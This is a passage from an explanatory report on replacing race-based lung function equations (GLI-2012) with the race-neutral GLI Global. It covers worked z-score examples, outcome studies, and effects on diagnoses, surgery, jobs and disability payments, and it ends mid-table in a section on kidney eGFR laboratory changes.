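Kidney specialists had checked candidate equations against a better measurement, but lung specialists had none to use. Bhakta (2023) notes in *Breaking Barriers* that lung testing also has no equivalent of cystatin C. Lung specialists therefore had to choose an equation by deciding which healthy people a patient should be compared with.

*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023) reports that the American Thoracic Society's 2021 workshop ended without consensus on this question. After five more research articles appeared, a majority of the participants, but not all, backed a switch to GLI Global.

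### How GLI Global was built

In *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) reweighted the records behind GLI-2012 and collected no new measurements. According to the Global Lung Function Initiative, those records came from 57,395 White, 8,255 South East Asian, 4,992 North East Asian and 3,545 African American people. Without reweighting, a single equation fitted to them would mostly describe the White participants, who made up 77 percent.

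Bowerman and colleagues used inverse probability weights, which give more weight to records from smaller groups, so that all four groups contribute equally. Each African American record counts as much as about 16 White records.

GLI Global is therefore an average of four racial and ethnic groups. It is "race-neutral" only in the sense that clinicians don't enter a patient's race when they use it, because the researchers needed every participant's group to calculate the weights. For this reason, Bhakta and colleagues call the equation a "race composite."

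Weighting the groups equally is itself a choice, and it gives the two East Asian groups half of the total weight, which matches the population of neither the United States nor Europe. Other populations have no weight. The GLI-2012 software guide, the Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), lists only African Americans in the Black group and counts participants from Mexico, Brazil, Algeria and Tunisia as White.

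The formulas show what changed. For a woman's expected FEV1 in litres, with height in centimetres and age in years, GLI-2012 uses:

M = exp(−9.6987 + 2.1211 × ln(height) − 0.0270 × ln(age) + group term + age term)

The age term comes from a lookup table. The group term is 0 for White women, −0.0149 for North East Asian women, −0.1208 for South East Asian women and −0.1484 for Black women. Because the formula exponentiates the sum, each group term scales the expected FEV1 by a fixed factor. A Black woman's expected FEV1 is 86 percent of a White woman's at the same age and height.

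GLI Global has no group term. The code file *R/getLMS_GLIgl.R*, from a software package for spirometry, gives the corresponding formula, which uses a new lookup table for age:

M = exp(−10.9017 + 2.3859 × ln(height) − 0.0764 × ln(age) + age term)

The height coefficient is larger than before, possibly because the groups differ in average height and height now accounts for part of the difference that the group terms used to capture.

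### One patient under different equations

The z-score depends on the expected value and on how widely healthy people vary around it:

z = ((measured/M)^L − 1)/(L × S)

M is the expected value. S is the coefficient of variation, the spread of healthy values relative to M. L corrects for skewness, where healthy values stretch further on one side of M than on the other. If L is 1, there is no skew, and the formula reduces to the percentage shortfall divided by the percentage spread.

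Bhakta gives the example of a 47-year-old woman, 165.1 cm tall, with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres. Under the GLI-2012 equation for Black patients, M is 2.53 litres, L is 1.154 and S is 0.1415. Dividing 2.0 by 2.53 gives 0.791, and raising that to the power of 1.154 gives 0.762. Subtracting 1 gives −0.238, and dividing that by L × S (0.163) gives a z-score of −1.46. This is above the cut-off of −1.64, so her result is normal.

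Calculating her exact result under GLI Global requires the published tables for its age term, but GLI-Other gives a close approximation. GLI-Other is the 2012 equation for people outside the four groups, and Bhakta describes its expected values as nearly identical to GLI Global's. The table includes a calculation from GLI-Other's published coefficients.

| Equation | Expected FEV1 | Lower limit of normal | Percent predicted | z-score |
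|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, Black | 2.53 L | 1.93 L | 79% | −1.46 |
| GLI-Other | 2.74 L | 2.15 L | 73% | −2.04 |
| GLI-2012, White | 2.94 L | 2.31 L | 68% | −2.43 |

The same measurement is normal by the first equation and abnormal by the other two. GLI Global has a wider normal range than GLI-Other because it covers differences between groups as well as within them. Her z-score would therefore be a little closer to zero under GLI Global, but the range would have to be nearly a quarter wider for her result to be normal.

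*A Tool to Help in Transition to “Race-Neutral” PFT Interpretation* (Cleveland Clinic, 2023) describes a 55-year-old Black man, 180 cm tall, with an FEV1 of 2.8 litres. His expected value is about 11 percent higher under GLI Global than under the race-based equation, so his result falls from 84 to 76 percent of predicted, below the common cut-off of 80 percent. The increase varies with age and height and can reach 20 percent for some Black women over 55.

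### Why most of the change is in restriction and severity

Doctors use spirometry to look for two main patterns. In obstruction, narrowed airways slow the air, so the patient blows out an unusually small share of the total in the first second, and the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is low. In restriction, the lungs hold less air, so FVC is low but the ratio is normal. Spirometry can only suggest restriction, so doctors confirm it by measuring total lung capacity.

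The race terms in GLI-2012 lowered expected FEV1 and FVC by similar proportions, so they barely changed the expected FEV1/FVC ratio. For example, if expected FEV1 is 3.00 litres and expected FVC is 3.75 litres, the ratio is 0.80. Lowering both by 14 percent gives 2.58 and 3.23 litres, and the ratio is still 0.80.

Measurements in children show the same thing. Forno and colleagues compared the equations in 24,630 patients aged 6 to 21 at two laboratories (Healio, 2024). Among Black patients, switching to GLI Global lowered the average z-score by 0.81 for FEV1 and 0.91 for FVC, but raised it by only 0.07 for the FEV1/FVC ratio. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* (Boas, Tan and Ren, 2025) adds that Black children were more likely to move from a normal pattern to a restrictive one, while more White children moved to a normal pattern.

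Removing race therefore has a limited effect on who meets the definition of obstruction, the pattern found in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a larger effect on who appears to have restriction. It also changes how severe a patient's obstruction looks, because doctors grade severity by FEV1.

For the follow-up test, most laboratories already compare total lung capacity with values from White populations, whatever the patient's race. Bhakta and colleagues warn that some patients will get conflicting results because spirometry and the follow-up test use different reference populations.

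### The alternatives to GLI Global

GLI-Other was available from 2012, and *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* classes it as race-neutral alongside GLI Global. GLI-Other averages the four equations, while GLI Global fits one equation to the reweighted data. Bowerman and colleagues found that the two fitted the data similarly well. The practical difference is that GLI-Other has a narrower normal range, so it labels more people abnormal even where the expected values are the same.

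Another option was to apply the White equation to all patients. This would leave White patients' results unchanged and lower Black patients' results further than GLI Global does. It would suit someone who believes that White participants' lungs are closest to healthy and that the lower averages in other groups reflect harm. But it would also make one racial group the standard for everyone else and label more healthy Black people as abnormal than the other options would.

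Laboratories could also report both results. *Race in pulmonary function test interpretation* (Bhakta, 2023) raises the possibility of including the old result for a limited time. A doctor following a patient over several years could then see that a sudden drop came from the change of equation. But this keeps race in the report, and patients like the 47-year-old woman would receive one normal and one abnormal result with no rule for choosing between them. Comparing the measurements in litres shows the trend without either equation.

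FEV1Q, the FEV1 quotient, is an adult's FEV1 divided by 0.5 litres for a man or 0.4 litres for a woman, which are roughly the lowest values found in adults with lung disease. The woman in the example has an FEV1Q of 5. The index measures how far a patient is from a dangerously low level, without using an expected value or the patient's race, height or age. It cannot show whether a result is unusual for someone of the patient's age and size, so it does not replace a reference equation in diagnosis.

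Bowerman and colleagues found that sitting height did not explain the differences in lung function between racial and ethnic groups. It had looked like the most direct substitute for race because researchers had long assumed that the groups differ in chest size for a given standing height. The study tested sitting height and its ratio to standing height in 6,984 participants in an American health survey, and sitting height made the equations slightly more precise. The results count against body proportions as the main explanation for the group differences, though other inherited differences remain possible.

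### What happened to patients whose results changed

Following patients over time can partly test whether the new labels are correct. If they are, Black patients whose results are abnormal only under GLI Global should do worse on average than Black patients whose results are normal under both equations.

Vyas and colleagues examined repeated tests taken between 1997 and 2020 from 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. They grouped patients by their first test and measured how fast FEV1 fell afterwards. The table shows the average yearly decline as a percentage of the first result.

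| FEV1 label under the two equations | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal under both | 1.59% | 1.97% |
| Changed by GLI Global | 2.06% (normal to abnormal) | 1.82% (abnormal to normal) |
| Abnormal under both | 1.89% | 2.45% |

The rates of decline fit the new labels, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Black patients newly labelled abnormal declined about as fast as those abnormal under both equations, and White patients newly labelled normal declined about as slowly as those normal under both. Only 110 Black patients had their FEV1 label changed, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their decline, 0.64 to 3.47 percent, includes the averages of both comparison groups.

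FVC did not show the same pattern. Among Black patients, FVC declined by 1.08 percent a year in those newly labelled abnormal and by a similar 1.16 percent in those who stayed normal. Vyas and colleagues suggest that deaths among the sickest patients may have distorted the FVC results. Median follow-up was 2.6 years, and the analysis did not adjust for smoking history because it was missing for about 35 percent of patients. The study weakly supports the new FEV1 labels but not the new FVC labels, which determine apparent restriction.

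Evidence on COPD is stronger, but it depends on how doctors grade severity. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Spirometry Interpretative Strategies*, studied 13,324 Black and White patients with COPD in the Johns Hopkins Health System. They graded each patient as mild, moderate or severe with both sets of equations, then looked at exacerbations, episodes when symptoms suddenly worsen.

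Patients whom GLI Global moved to a more severe grade had 2.34 times the odds of an exacerbation when grades were based on z-score cut-offs. The odds ratio was only 1.08 with percent-predicted cut-offs, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Patients who moved to a milder grade had lower odds with either method.

The choice of cut-off also affected whose grade changed. With percent predicted, the grade changed for 20.2 percent of Black patients and 6.1 percent of White patients. With z-scores, it changed for 12.6 percent and 12.3 percent. This is probably because z-scores account for GLI Global's wider normal range and percent predicted does not. A laboratory that changes its equation but keeps its old percentage cut-offs reclassifies a different set of patients than one that uses z-scores, with less evidence that the more severe grades are correct.

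GLI Global generally moves Black patients to more severe grades and White patients to milder ones, so these odds ratios could partly reflect other causes of exacerbations that differ between the groups, such as air pollution or access to treatment.

### Equal accuracy overall and errors in individual patients

Studies of mortality usually report a C statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a lower z-score than a randomly chosen person who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. In a national American survey, the C statistic for FEV1 in predicting death from any cause within ten years was 0.620 with both GLI-2012 and GLI Global. Across other outcomes, including breathlessness, hospital admission, new asthma and death on the transplant waiting list, the two sets of equations differed by at most about 0.01.

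This shows that adding race does not help rank people by risk, but one equation could still be more accurate than the other for a particular patient. Among Black women of the same age and height, switching equations lowers every z-score but does not change their order, so the C statistic within that group stays the same even if the cut-off is now in the wrong place.

The equations do differ when the lower limit of normal is used as a fixed cut-off. For most of the outcomes studied, GLI Global identified more of the Black participants who had the outcome, but also labelled more of those without it as abnormal. Among White and Hispanic participants, it missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms. A missed diagnosis can delay treatment and a false one can lead to someone losing a job, so which error is worse depends on the decision.

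Bhakta and colleagues rely instead on studies showing that a single set of equations better matches the link between lung function and survival in Black and White people. This is a better argument for a common standard than the C statistic, because it concerns what a result means. But the finding is about averages, and Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge that the studies do not show cause or cover many uses of the test in individual patients.

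Even a well-chosen equation is imprecise near the limit. The Global Lungs Initiative warned that a group's average in a reference sample can differ from the true population average by up to 0.3 z-scores, even with more than 1,000 people. The 47-year-old woman's z-score was only 0.18 above the limit under the old equation, so an error of that size could put her below it. Bhakta and colleagues advise doctors to interpret results near the limit cautiously and to consider the patient's history, scans and other tests.

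### The dispute over healthy people

Critics mainly object that GLI Global labels healthy people as sick. The Hospitalist, citing the lung-testing specialist Townsend, warns of a dramatic increase in abnormal findings among non-White people without symptoms, which could disqualify them from jobs or military service. The concern dates back to at least 1978, when a federal standard for cotton dust proposed a 15 percent race adjustment so that employers could interpret the tests "without inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices", according to Bhakta and colleagues.

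Each group's lower limit is set so that about 5 percent of its healthy members fall below it. A rough estimate from the GLI-2012 coefficients, for women aged 47 and 165 cm tall, is that about 14 percent of healthy Black women and 2 percent of healthy White women would fall below the GLI-Other limit. If laboratories used the White equation for everyone, about 27 percent of healthy Black women would be below the limit. GLI Global has a wider range, so its figure for Black women should be somewhat lower than 14 percent, but still above 5.

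*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, a retrospective study, makes the statistical case for keeping race. Equations that included race fitted the data better, and removing it produced a false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) of 45 percent for airway obstruction in Black people. The better fit confirms that average lung function differs between racial groups, which neither side disputes. The 45 percent figure is less persuasive, because calling a new diagnosis false on spirometry alone assumes that the race-specific result was correct.

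Defenders of GLI Global reply that the "healthy" participants could have been born prematurely or grown up with poor nutrition or repeated infections, so a race-specific standard may count damage as normal. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) cite nine publications in which race-neutral results agreed more closely with symptoms, COPD exacerbations, abnormal scans or deaths. Stanojevic also worked on the American Thoracic Society statement.

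The reply does not fully answer the objection, because much of the evidence comes from people who already had lung disease or were having surgery, while the critics are concerned with people who feel well and take the test for a job. GLI Global also uses the same participants, so any lung damage among them lowers its expected values too, a fault its defenders find in the old equations. Cooper and Stanojevic concede that all reference equations rest on an outdated idea of health and that researchers have included too few people from diverse backgrounds.

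The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Bhakta and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep using race, but they report significant concerns within their panel that the harms of switching were poorly understood and that no policies protected patients from them. They recommend re-evaluating cut-offs that lack evidence of benefit, including those used in employment decisions. For a firefighter, that would mean testing how much lung function the job requires, instead of asking whether the applicant's result is typical of healthy people.

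## Counting who gains or loses a lung diagnosis, a treatment or a payment

Surgeons, employers and government agencies use cut-offs on lung test results to make decisions, and switching from GLI-2012 to GLI Global moves some patients across those cut-offs. In the broadest attempt to count these patients, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated that a nationwide switch would change whether 12.5 million Americans are classified as having impaired breathing.

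That figure is a projection, and most of the people included in it will never take the test. Several hospitals have since recalculated their own patients' results, which shows more directly how often a real test report changes.

### A projection for the whole country

Diao's team combined spirometry results for 369,077 people from four sources: a national American health survey, a multi-ethnic American study of artery disease, the UK Biobank health study of British volunteers, and the OPTN's lung transplant records. The UK Biobank supplied 290,136 of these people. The national projections are based on only 17,067 people, who took part in the American survey between 2007 and 2012.

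The team calculated each person's result with both sets of equations and applied the published cut-offs for each diagnosis, job or payment. They then weighted the participants to represent the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a usable breathing test. Each participant stands for about 14,600 people on average.

| Classification | People whose status changes | Black people | White people |
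|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructive impairment | 3.20 million | no clear change | 2.01 million more |
| Non-obstructive impairment | 9.62 million | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 1.66 million | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Ineligible for firefighting | 2.28 million | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment for compensation | 1.58 million | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |

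Non-obstructive impairment means a low FEV1 or FVC with a normal ratio between them, and it often leads to further tests for restriction. Switching to GLI Global raises the number of Black people with this finding by 141 percent, from roughly 1.7 million to 4.0 million, and lowers the number of White people with it by 69 percent, from roughly 7.8 million to 2.4 million. The national total falls by 4.7 million.

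Obstruction increases among White people because GLI Global sets the lower limit for the FEV1/FVC ratio slightly higher in most groups. Removing race hardly affects the ratio, but enough White Americans are close to the limit for a small shift to affect 2 million of them.

Among people with COPD, 508,000 would move to a more severe grade and 1.54 million to a milder one.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the additional non-obstructive findings among Black people runs from 1.93 to 2.75 million. It accounts for the error from sampling 17,067 people, but not for how many of those reclassified would ever meet a doctor, employer or agency that uses the result.

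Diao's team estimated that 754,000 Black adults would lose eligibility for firefighting. The team applied a national fire-service standard to all adults aged 18 to 65 exposed to dust or fumes at work, but the whole country has only about 1 million active firefighters. Diao says in Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024) that many of the people in the estimate "have no intention of working as firefighters".

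### What hospitals found in their own records

Hospital archives contain only people whom a doctor had some reason to test. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* covers 2,722 Black and 5,709 White patients whom a University of Pennsylvania laboratory tested between 2010 and 2020. With the race-neutral GLI Global equations, the share of patients with restriction rose from 26.8 to 37.5 percent among Black patients and fell from 22.6 to 18.0 percent among White patients. The share with obstruction did not change significantly in either group.

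The smaller "nonspecific" category, in which FEV1 or FVC is low but their ratio and total lung capacity are normal, moved in the same direction. It rose from 3.2 to 6.5 percent of Black patients and fell from 8.7 to 4.0 percent of White patients. In addition, 22.8 percent of Black patients moved to a more severe grade of impairment, and 19.3 percent of White patients moved to a milder one.

Restriction and the nonspecific pattern together correspond roughly to Diao's non-obstructive impairment. Their combined share among Black patients in Pennsylvania rose from 30 to 44 percent, an increase of about half, while in the national projection the share more than doubles. The relative increase is smaller in Pennsylvania because many hospital patients are ill enough to have an abnormal result with either equation. The 14-point rise still means a new finding for about one Black patient in seven.

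The race-neutral lung equations changed fewer results for White children than for Black children. Forno and colleagues studied 24,630 children and young adults. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which ran one of the study's two laboratories, reports that the number of normal tests fell by 19.5 percent among Black children and rose by 7.3 percent among White children.

The hospital attributes the change in Black children largely to reclassification from "dysanapsis" to obstruction. In dysanapsis, the airways are narrow for the size of the lungs, which typically produces a low ratio with a normal FEV1 and FVC. If the new equation makes FEV1 abnormal too, the same child appears to have an obstructive disease such as asthma. More children can therefore have an obstructive pattern even though their ratios have barely changed. The researchers expect some of these children to have further tests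 or start inhaled steroids.

Smokers' new labels are also easy to misread. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* reports that, in two groups of smokers, race-neutral equations moved 17.3 and 19.0 percent of Black participants to a worse category on a scale that doctors use for COPD. Most of those who moved went from the normal category to one for people with a low FEV1 and a normal ratio, who do not meet the definition of COPD.

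### When a laboratory changes more than spirometry

The largest changes were at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor or uninsured patients. Russell, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, recalculated the results of 7,877 patients, 89 percent of them Black. They replaced the equations for total lung capacity and gas transfer (how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood) as well as those for spirometry.

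| Abnormal result | Black patients, old and new | White patients, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Low FEV1 | 37.4% → 52.1% | 48.0% → 38.0% |
| Low FVC | 32.4% → 48.4% | 38.0% → 26.1% |
| Low total lung capacity | 6.7% → 40.8% | 12.7% → 17.8% |
| Low gas transfer | 30.3% → 45.3% | no significant change |
| Restrictive pattern overall | 6.1% → 36.6% | 11.9% → 16.6% |

The changes in FEV1 and FVC, about 15 percentage points among Black patients, are close to the Pennsylvania figures. The sixfold increase in low total lung capacity has other causes. Two earlier practices at Grady had made small lungs look normal. Grady lowered the expected lung volumes of Black patients by 12 percent, and for men it also used reference values from 1964 that were based on "healthy" people, many of whom smoked.

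The replacement equations for lung volumes and gas transfer come from White populations only. For Grady's Black patients, they therefore replaced a racial correction with a White standard, while the new spirometry equation, GLI Global, replaced it with an average of four groups. Only the change in spirometry results shows the effect of GLI Global.

The results for White patients at Grady confirm that the other equations mattered. After the switch, fewer had a low FVC but more had restriction, because that diagnosis depends on total lung capacity. In Pennsylvania, restriction became less common among White patients.

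Overall, 44.3 percent of Black patients at Grady received a different interpretation, compared with 16.8 percent of White patients and 14.5 percent of Hispanic patients. Russell and colleagues caution that these percentages do not show better detection of disease, and that a laboratory that had previously used other equations would get different numbers.

### Treatments

*The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests among Veterans* (Spece, Hee Wai and colleagues, 2024) estimated how a single equation would change eligibility for three treatments among 44,892 veterans with COPD. They were aged 40 to 89 and had their lung function tested at 21 facilities between 2010 and 2019. The table gives the change in the number of veterans whose lung function met the cut-off for each treatment.

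| Treatment | Black veterans | White veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Lung resection for cancer | 11.1% fewer | 8.1% more |
| Lung volume reduction surgery | 3.8% more | 3.3% fewer |
| Evaluation for a lung transplant | 1.2% more | 0.9% fewer |

**Lung cancer surgery.** Before removing part of a lung, a surgeon must judge whether the rest will be enough for the patient. A lower result from a race-neutral equation can keep a Black patient from an operation that might cure the cancer, or spare them one that their lungs could not withstand. Scientific American's *Removing Race from Tests for Lung Disease Could Benefit Millions* describes an experiment in which surgeons recommended the more extensive operation for Black patients less often when they saw race-neutral results.

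The new equation would justify this caution if it predicted complications better, but *Association of Preoperative Lung Function with Complications after Lobectomy*, a study of patients who had a lobe of the lung removed for cancer, found no meaningful difference between the equations. However, race was associated with complications beyond what the lung function results predicted, and this association was stronger with race-neutral results than with race-specific ones. A hospital that changes its equation but keeps its old cut-off will therefore operate on different patients without being better able to predict who will have complications.

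In severe emphysema, damaged parts of the lung trap air and crowd the healthier parts. Surgeons can remove some of the damaged tissue, an operation called lung volume reduction, but they reserve it for patients with very poor lung function. The switch therefore makes more Black veterans eligible. A Black patient with both emphysema and a lung tumour could become eligible for this operation but lose access to surgery for the tumour because of the same FEV1.

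Spirometry can affect who is referred for a lung transplant and, under older rules, how soon they get one. Diao's team recalculated priority for the 1,399 people on the American waiting list at the start of 2020, when the priority score used FVC for patients with restrictive diseases.

Changing the equation would have moved 1,243 of the candidates to a different position. About half of them, 611, would have kept the same score and moved only because other candidates' scores changed. Asian and Black candidates would have moved up by 21.2 places on average and waited 4.3 fewer days. Hispanic and White candidates would have moved down by 4.3 places and waited 1.1 more days.

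Some candidates would have moved further than average. For a 72-year-old Black woman with an FVC of 1.96 litres, percent predicted would have fallen from 75 to 65. She would have moved up 150 places, shortening her expected wait by 4.6 weeks. The candidate who lost the most would have moved down 80 places and waited 2.5 weeks longer.

These results describe a system that was replaced in 2023. Its score had already stopped using spirometry after a 2021 update, and the new system does not use it either. The choice of equation can still affect who gets onto the list, because doctors consider lung function when they refer patients.

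Pulmonary fibrosis scars and shrinks the lungs, and doctors track it by FVC as a percentage of the predicted value. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that race-specific percentages can lead doctors to miss the disease in Black patients and can affect eligibility for treatment. GLI Global raises White patients' percentages, so early disease could be harder to notice in some of them.

### Jobs and military service

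Employers and the armed forces use spirometry mainly to exclude people, so a lower result is usually a disadvantage. *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry* (Holley, Oweis and colleagues, 2025) compared the equations in 1,632 active-duty American service members who took the test before deployment. The race-neutral equation made abnormal results more common among Black members and less common among White and Hispanic members.

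Only 155 of the 1,632 would have needed the test under the military's current rules. Among those 155, abnormal results rose from 9.8 to 11.6 percent, or by about three people. The effect on deployment looks small in this group because the military tests few people and most of them have healthy lungs.

Employers also test the lungs of workers who will be exposed to silica or cotton dust. Testing before the work starts can protect someone whose lungs are already damaged, but it can also keep a healthy person from getting the job. Laboratories can't always choose which equation to use. In July 2025, Khazanchi and colleagues reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) still required race-based equations in certain programmes.

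The same reading can exclude a person from a job and support a claim for compensation. In the Cleveland Clinic's example, the FEV1 of a 55-year-old Black man falls from 84 to 76 percent of predicted. Suppose that his FEV1/FVC ratio is 0.74 and that he has never had asthma:

- **Firefighting.** Under the fire-service standard, an FEV1 below 80 percent with a ratio below 0.75 disqualifies an applicant. He was eligible under the old equation and is ineligible under GLI Global.
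- **Workers' compensation.** In the American Medical Association's 2008 guide, an FEV1 of 65 to 79 percent counts as the mildest class of impairment. He had no impairment under the old equation and has a rating under GLI Global.
- **Veterans' compensation.** If he has a lung condition from military service, nothing changes. The VA schedule gives a 10 percent disability rating for a ratio between 0.71 and 0.80, and the ratio of two measured volumes does not depend on a reference equation.

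### Disability pay

Doctors weigh a surgical patient's lung function together with scans, other tests and general health. Disability assessors often have less freedom. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the American Thoracic Society's working group, told Undark that insurers and government administrators use a chart to set the level of impairment from the lung test alone.

Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Undark about a worker with severe symptoms who came for a disability assessment. His results were normal according to the equation for Black patients. When the worker mentioned that one of his parents was White, the staff changed his race in the system, and the same results showed significant disability.

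Most American states refer to some edition of the American Medical Association's guide in workers' compensation cases. Only Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin have their own lung rating systems that override it. According to Khazanchi and colleagues, the guide's editorial panel accepted a proposal in July 2024 to adopt GLI Global, but the change had not appeared in the guide a year later. When it does appear, it will not apply to every worker, because some state laws require older editions.

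A federal programme for sick nuclear weapons workers pays $2,500 for each percentage point of impairment, up to $250,000, so a ten-point change in a worker's impairment rating changes the payment by $25,000. Social Security disability benefits should hardly change, because that programme already uses one standard for all races.

A more severe COPD grade can also raise a patient's life insurance premium. Life insurers charge people with some lung conditions 50 to 175 percent more than the standard rate. The same test could therefore increase both a Black patient's disability payment and their insurance premium.

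White workers are more likely to lose compensation. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time so that payments do not stop suddenly, but they also argue that the earlier ratings were no more accurate than the new ones. David Jones, who co-wrote *Hidden in plain sight*, similarly told Undark that losing a payment does not mean the person was justly receiving it before.

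The lower payment may still be wrong, because the ratings assume that FEV1 indicates how much a person can do, and the evidence for this is weak. Khazanchi and colleagues report that in early studies, exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150 percent. They would give more weight to symptoms, the need for oxygen and the demands of the person's job. A worker who loses income after the switch can fairly object if nobody has checked whether he can still do his work.

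### The dispute over veterans' payments

Diao's team projected that GLI Global would increase yearly disability payments to Black veterans by $1.10 billion, or 17.1 percent, and reduce payments to White veterans by $0.52 billion, or 1.15 percent. In all, payments to 413,000 veterans would change.

Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the VA questioned these estimates and expected a smaller effect. The article gives neither the department's reasons nor a competing figure, but a possible reason the projection is too high can be found in its own numbers.

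The 216,000 Black veterans who would gain are 9.5 percent of the Black veterans in the calculation, which implies a total of about 2.3 million. The 150,000 White veterans who would lose are 1.0 percent of about 15 million. These totals are close to the number of all Black and White veterans in the country, but the VA pays only those with a disability connected to their service, and few veterans have a lung condition that qualifies.

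The payments before the switch are also too large. If $1.10 billion is 17.1 percent of what Black veterans receive, they receive about $6.4 billion. By the same calculation, White veterans receive about $45 billion. The sum is roughly half of what the VA spent on disability compensation in 2022, yet respiratory conditions account for less than 5 percent of service-connected disabilities.

A likely reason is the schedule's 10 percent rating for a ratio between 0.71 and 0.80. Many healthy people have a ratio in this range by middle age. In the UK Biobank, where the median age was 57, the median ratio was 0.77. A model that applies the schedule to every veteran will therefore assign payments to millions of people who have no lung condition and have never made a claim.

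The amounts per person are more believable. Diao and colleagues projected an average gain of about $5,100 a year for affected Black veterans. Using VA data, Spece and colleagues estimated an increase of $398 a month, or about $4,800 a year, for some Black veterans with COPD. The two studies differ more for White veterans, with an average loss of about $3,500 a year in Diao's projection and $7,100 in the VA data.

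The VA's data therefore suggest that the switch affects far fewer people than the projection assumes, not that its effect on those people is minor. For a White veteran with COPD whose rating falls, the loss could be twice Diao's average.

Because the rating scale has only a few steps, a small change in FEV1 can make a large difference to a veteran's payment. In Diao's projection, 37 percent of the Black veterans who gain would receive $1,991 more a year, the difference between no rating and a 10 percent rating. Another 2.9 percent would receive $27,600 more, the difference between a 60 percent rating and a 100 percent rating. A veteran whose FEV1 is 40 percent of predicted gets the 60 percent rating, while one at 39 percent gets the 100 percent rating.

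### From a changed result to a changed decision

All of these counts assume that a decision follows automatically once a result crosses a cut-off, but early experience suggests that in medical care it often does not. The University of Colorado switched to a similar race-neutral equation in 2022, and a survey of about 250 patients there found little change in eligibility for transplants. Jeffrey Sippel, a critical care doctor at the university, told Undark that a panel of specialists decides on lung cancer surgery and that one number is not enough to make that decision.

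A few weeks after Boston Medical Center made the switch, the head of its lung laboratory had not yet seen a patient whose status changed. That period is too short to be strong evidence, especially since interpretations changed for a large share of Black patients in the Pennsylvania and Atlanta archives. If doctors rely mainly on other evidence, the reports can change often while treatment rarely does.

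For payments and jobs, by contrast, an official may have to follow the cut-off whatever a doctor thinks. The main uncertainty is whether the agency will adopt the new equation and apply it to people who already have a rating. Diao's projection assumes both. If an agency used GLI Global only for new claims, current recipients would keep their payments, and Black veterans with low ratings would have to apply again to benefit.

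## Installing the new equations in laboratories and records

A new equation affects patients only after someone programs it into the laboratory's computer or the spirometer. The laboratory must also decide what to do with old results and warn the people who read its reports. Installing the new kidney equations mostly meant editing a formula in a central computer. Lung laboratories often had to upgrade or replace equipment first, and some had still not adopted the new equations in March 2026, almost three years after the American Thoracic Society recommended them.

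### Reprogramming a kidney laboratory

A clinical laboratory's computer calculates eGFR when it reports a creatinine result, so one change to the formula covers every patient. *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022) describes the reprogramming as relatively simple for a laboratory that already used CKD-EPI 2009, because only the numbers change.

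Programming mistakes are most likely where the curve changes slope, at a creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL for women and 0.9 for men. Miller and colleagues suggest programming a separate formula for each side of that point and testing the results there. In the National Kidney Foundation's test values, an 18-year-old man has an eGFR of 127 at a creatinine of 0.90 and 125 at 0.91. A program that still used the formula for lower creatinine at 0.91 would give 127 for both values.

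Most laboratories had been reporting two results for each adult, one for use if the patient was Black and one for use otherwise. CPL, a testing laboratory, replaced the two with a single result on 13 December 2021, less than three months after the national task force's final report.

The single eGFR result needs its own name and code in the electronic health record, and staff have to reconnect any alert that relied on the old names. An alert set at an eGFR of 60 will also flag different patients after the switch, even if nobody edits it. New codes normally take at least six months, but *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee responsible issued these within days.

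For many laboratories, the switch changed more than the race term because they were not already using CKD-EPI 2009. In a 2019 survey that Miller and colleagues cite, only 34 percent of laboratories used that equation, while 43 percent used the MDRD equation and 23 percent used an equation unsuited to modern creatinine tests. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Updates* announced a move from MDRD to CKD-EPI 2021 on 26 February 2022 and an increase in the highest reported value from 60 to 150. Patients whose reports had shown only that their eGFR was above 60 could now see a number.

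Miller and colleagues recommend that the laboratory director and kidney specialists lead the effort to warn clinicians about the change. Their list of people to notify includes primary care doctors, heart and diabetes specialists, pharmacists, dietitians, transplant staff and researchers whose trials use eGFR to select participants. The National Kidney Foundation wrote model comments for laboratory reports, one to give the date of the change beforehand and another to name the new equation afterwards.

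### The false trend on the day of the switch

Doctors follow kidney disease by comparing results over several years, so switching equations partway through can look like a change in the patient's kidney function. The table shows the yearly eGFR of two men whose creatinine stays at 1.5 mg/dL. Their laboratory switches equations after the third test.

| Age | Equation | Black man | Other man |
|---|---|---|---|
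| 48 | CKD-EPI 2009 | 63 | 54 |
| 49 | CKD-EPI 2009 | 62 | 54 |
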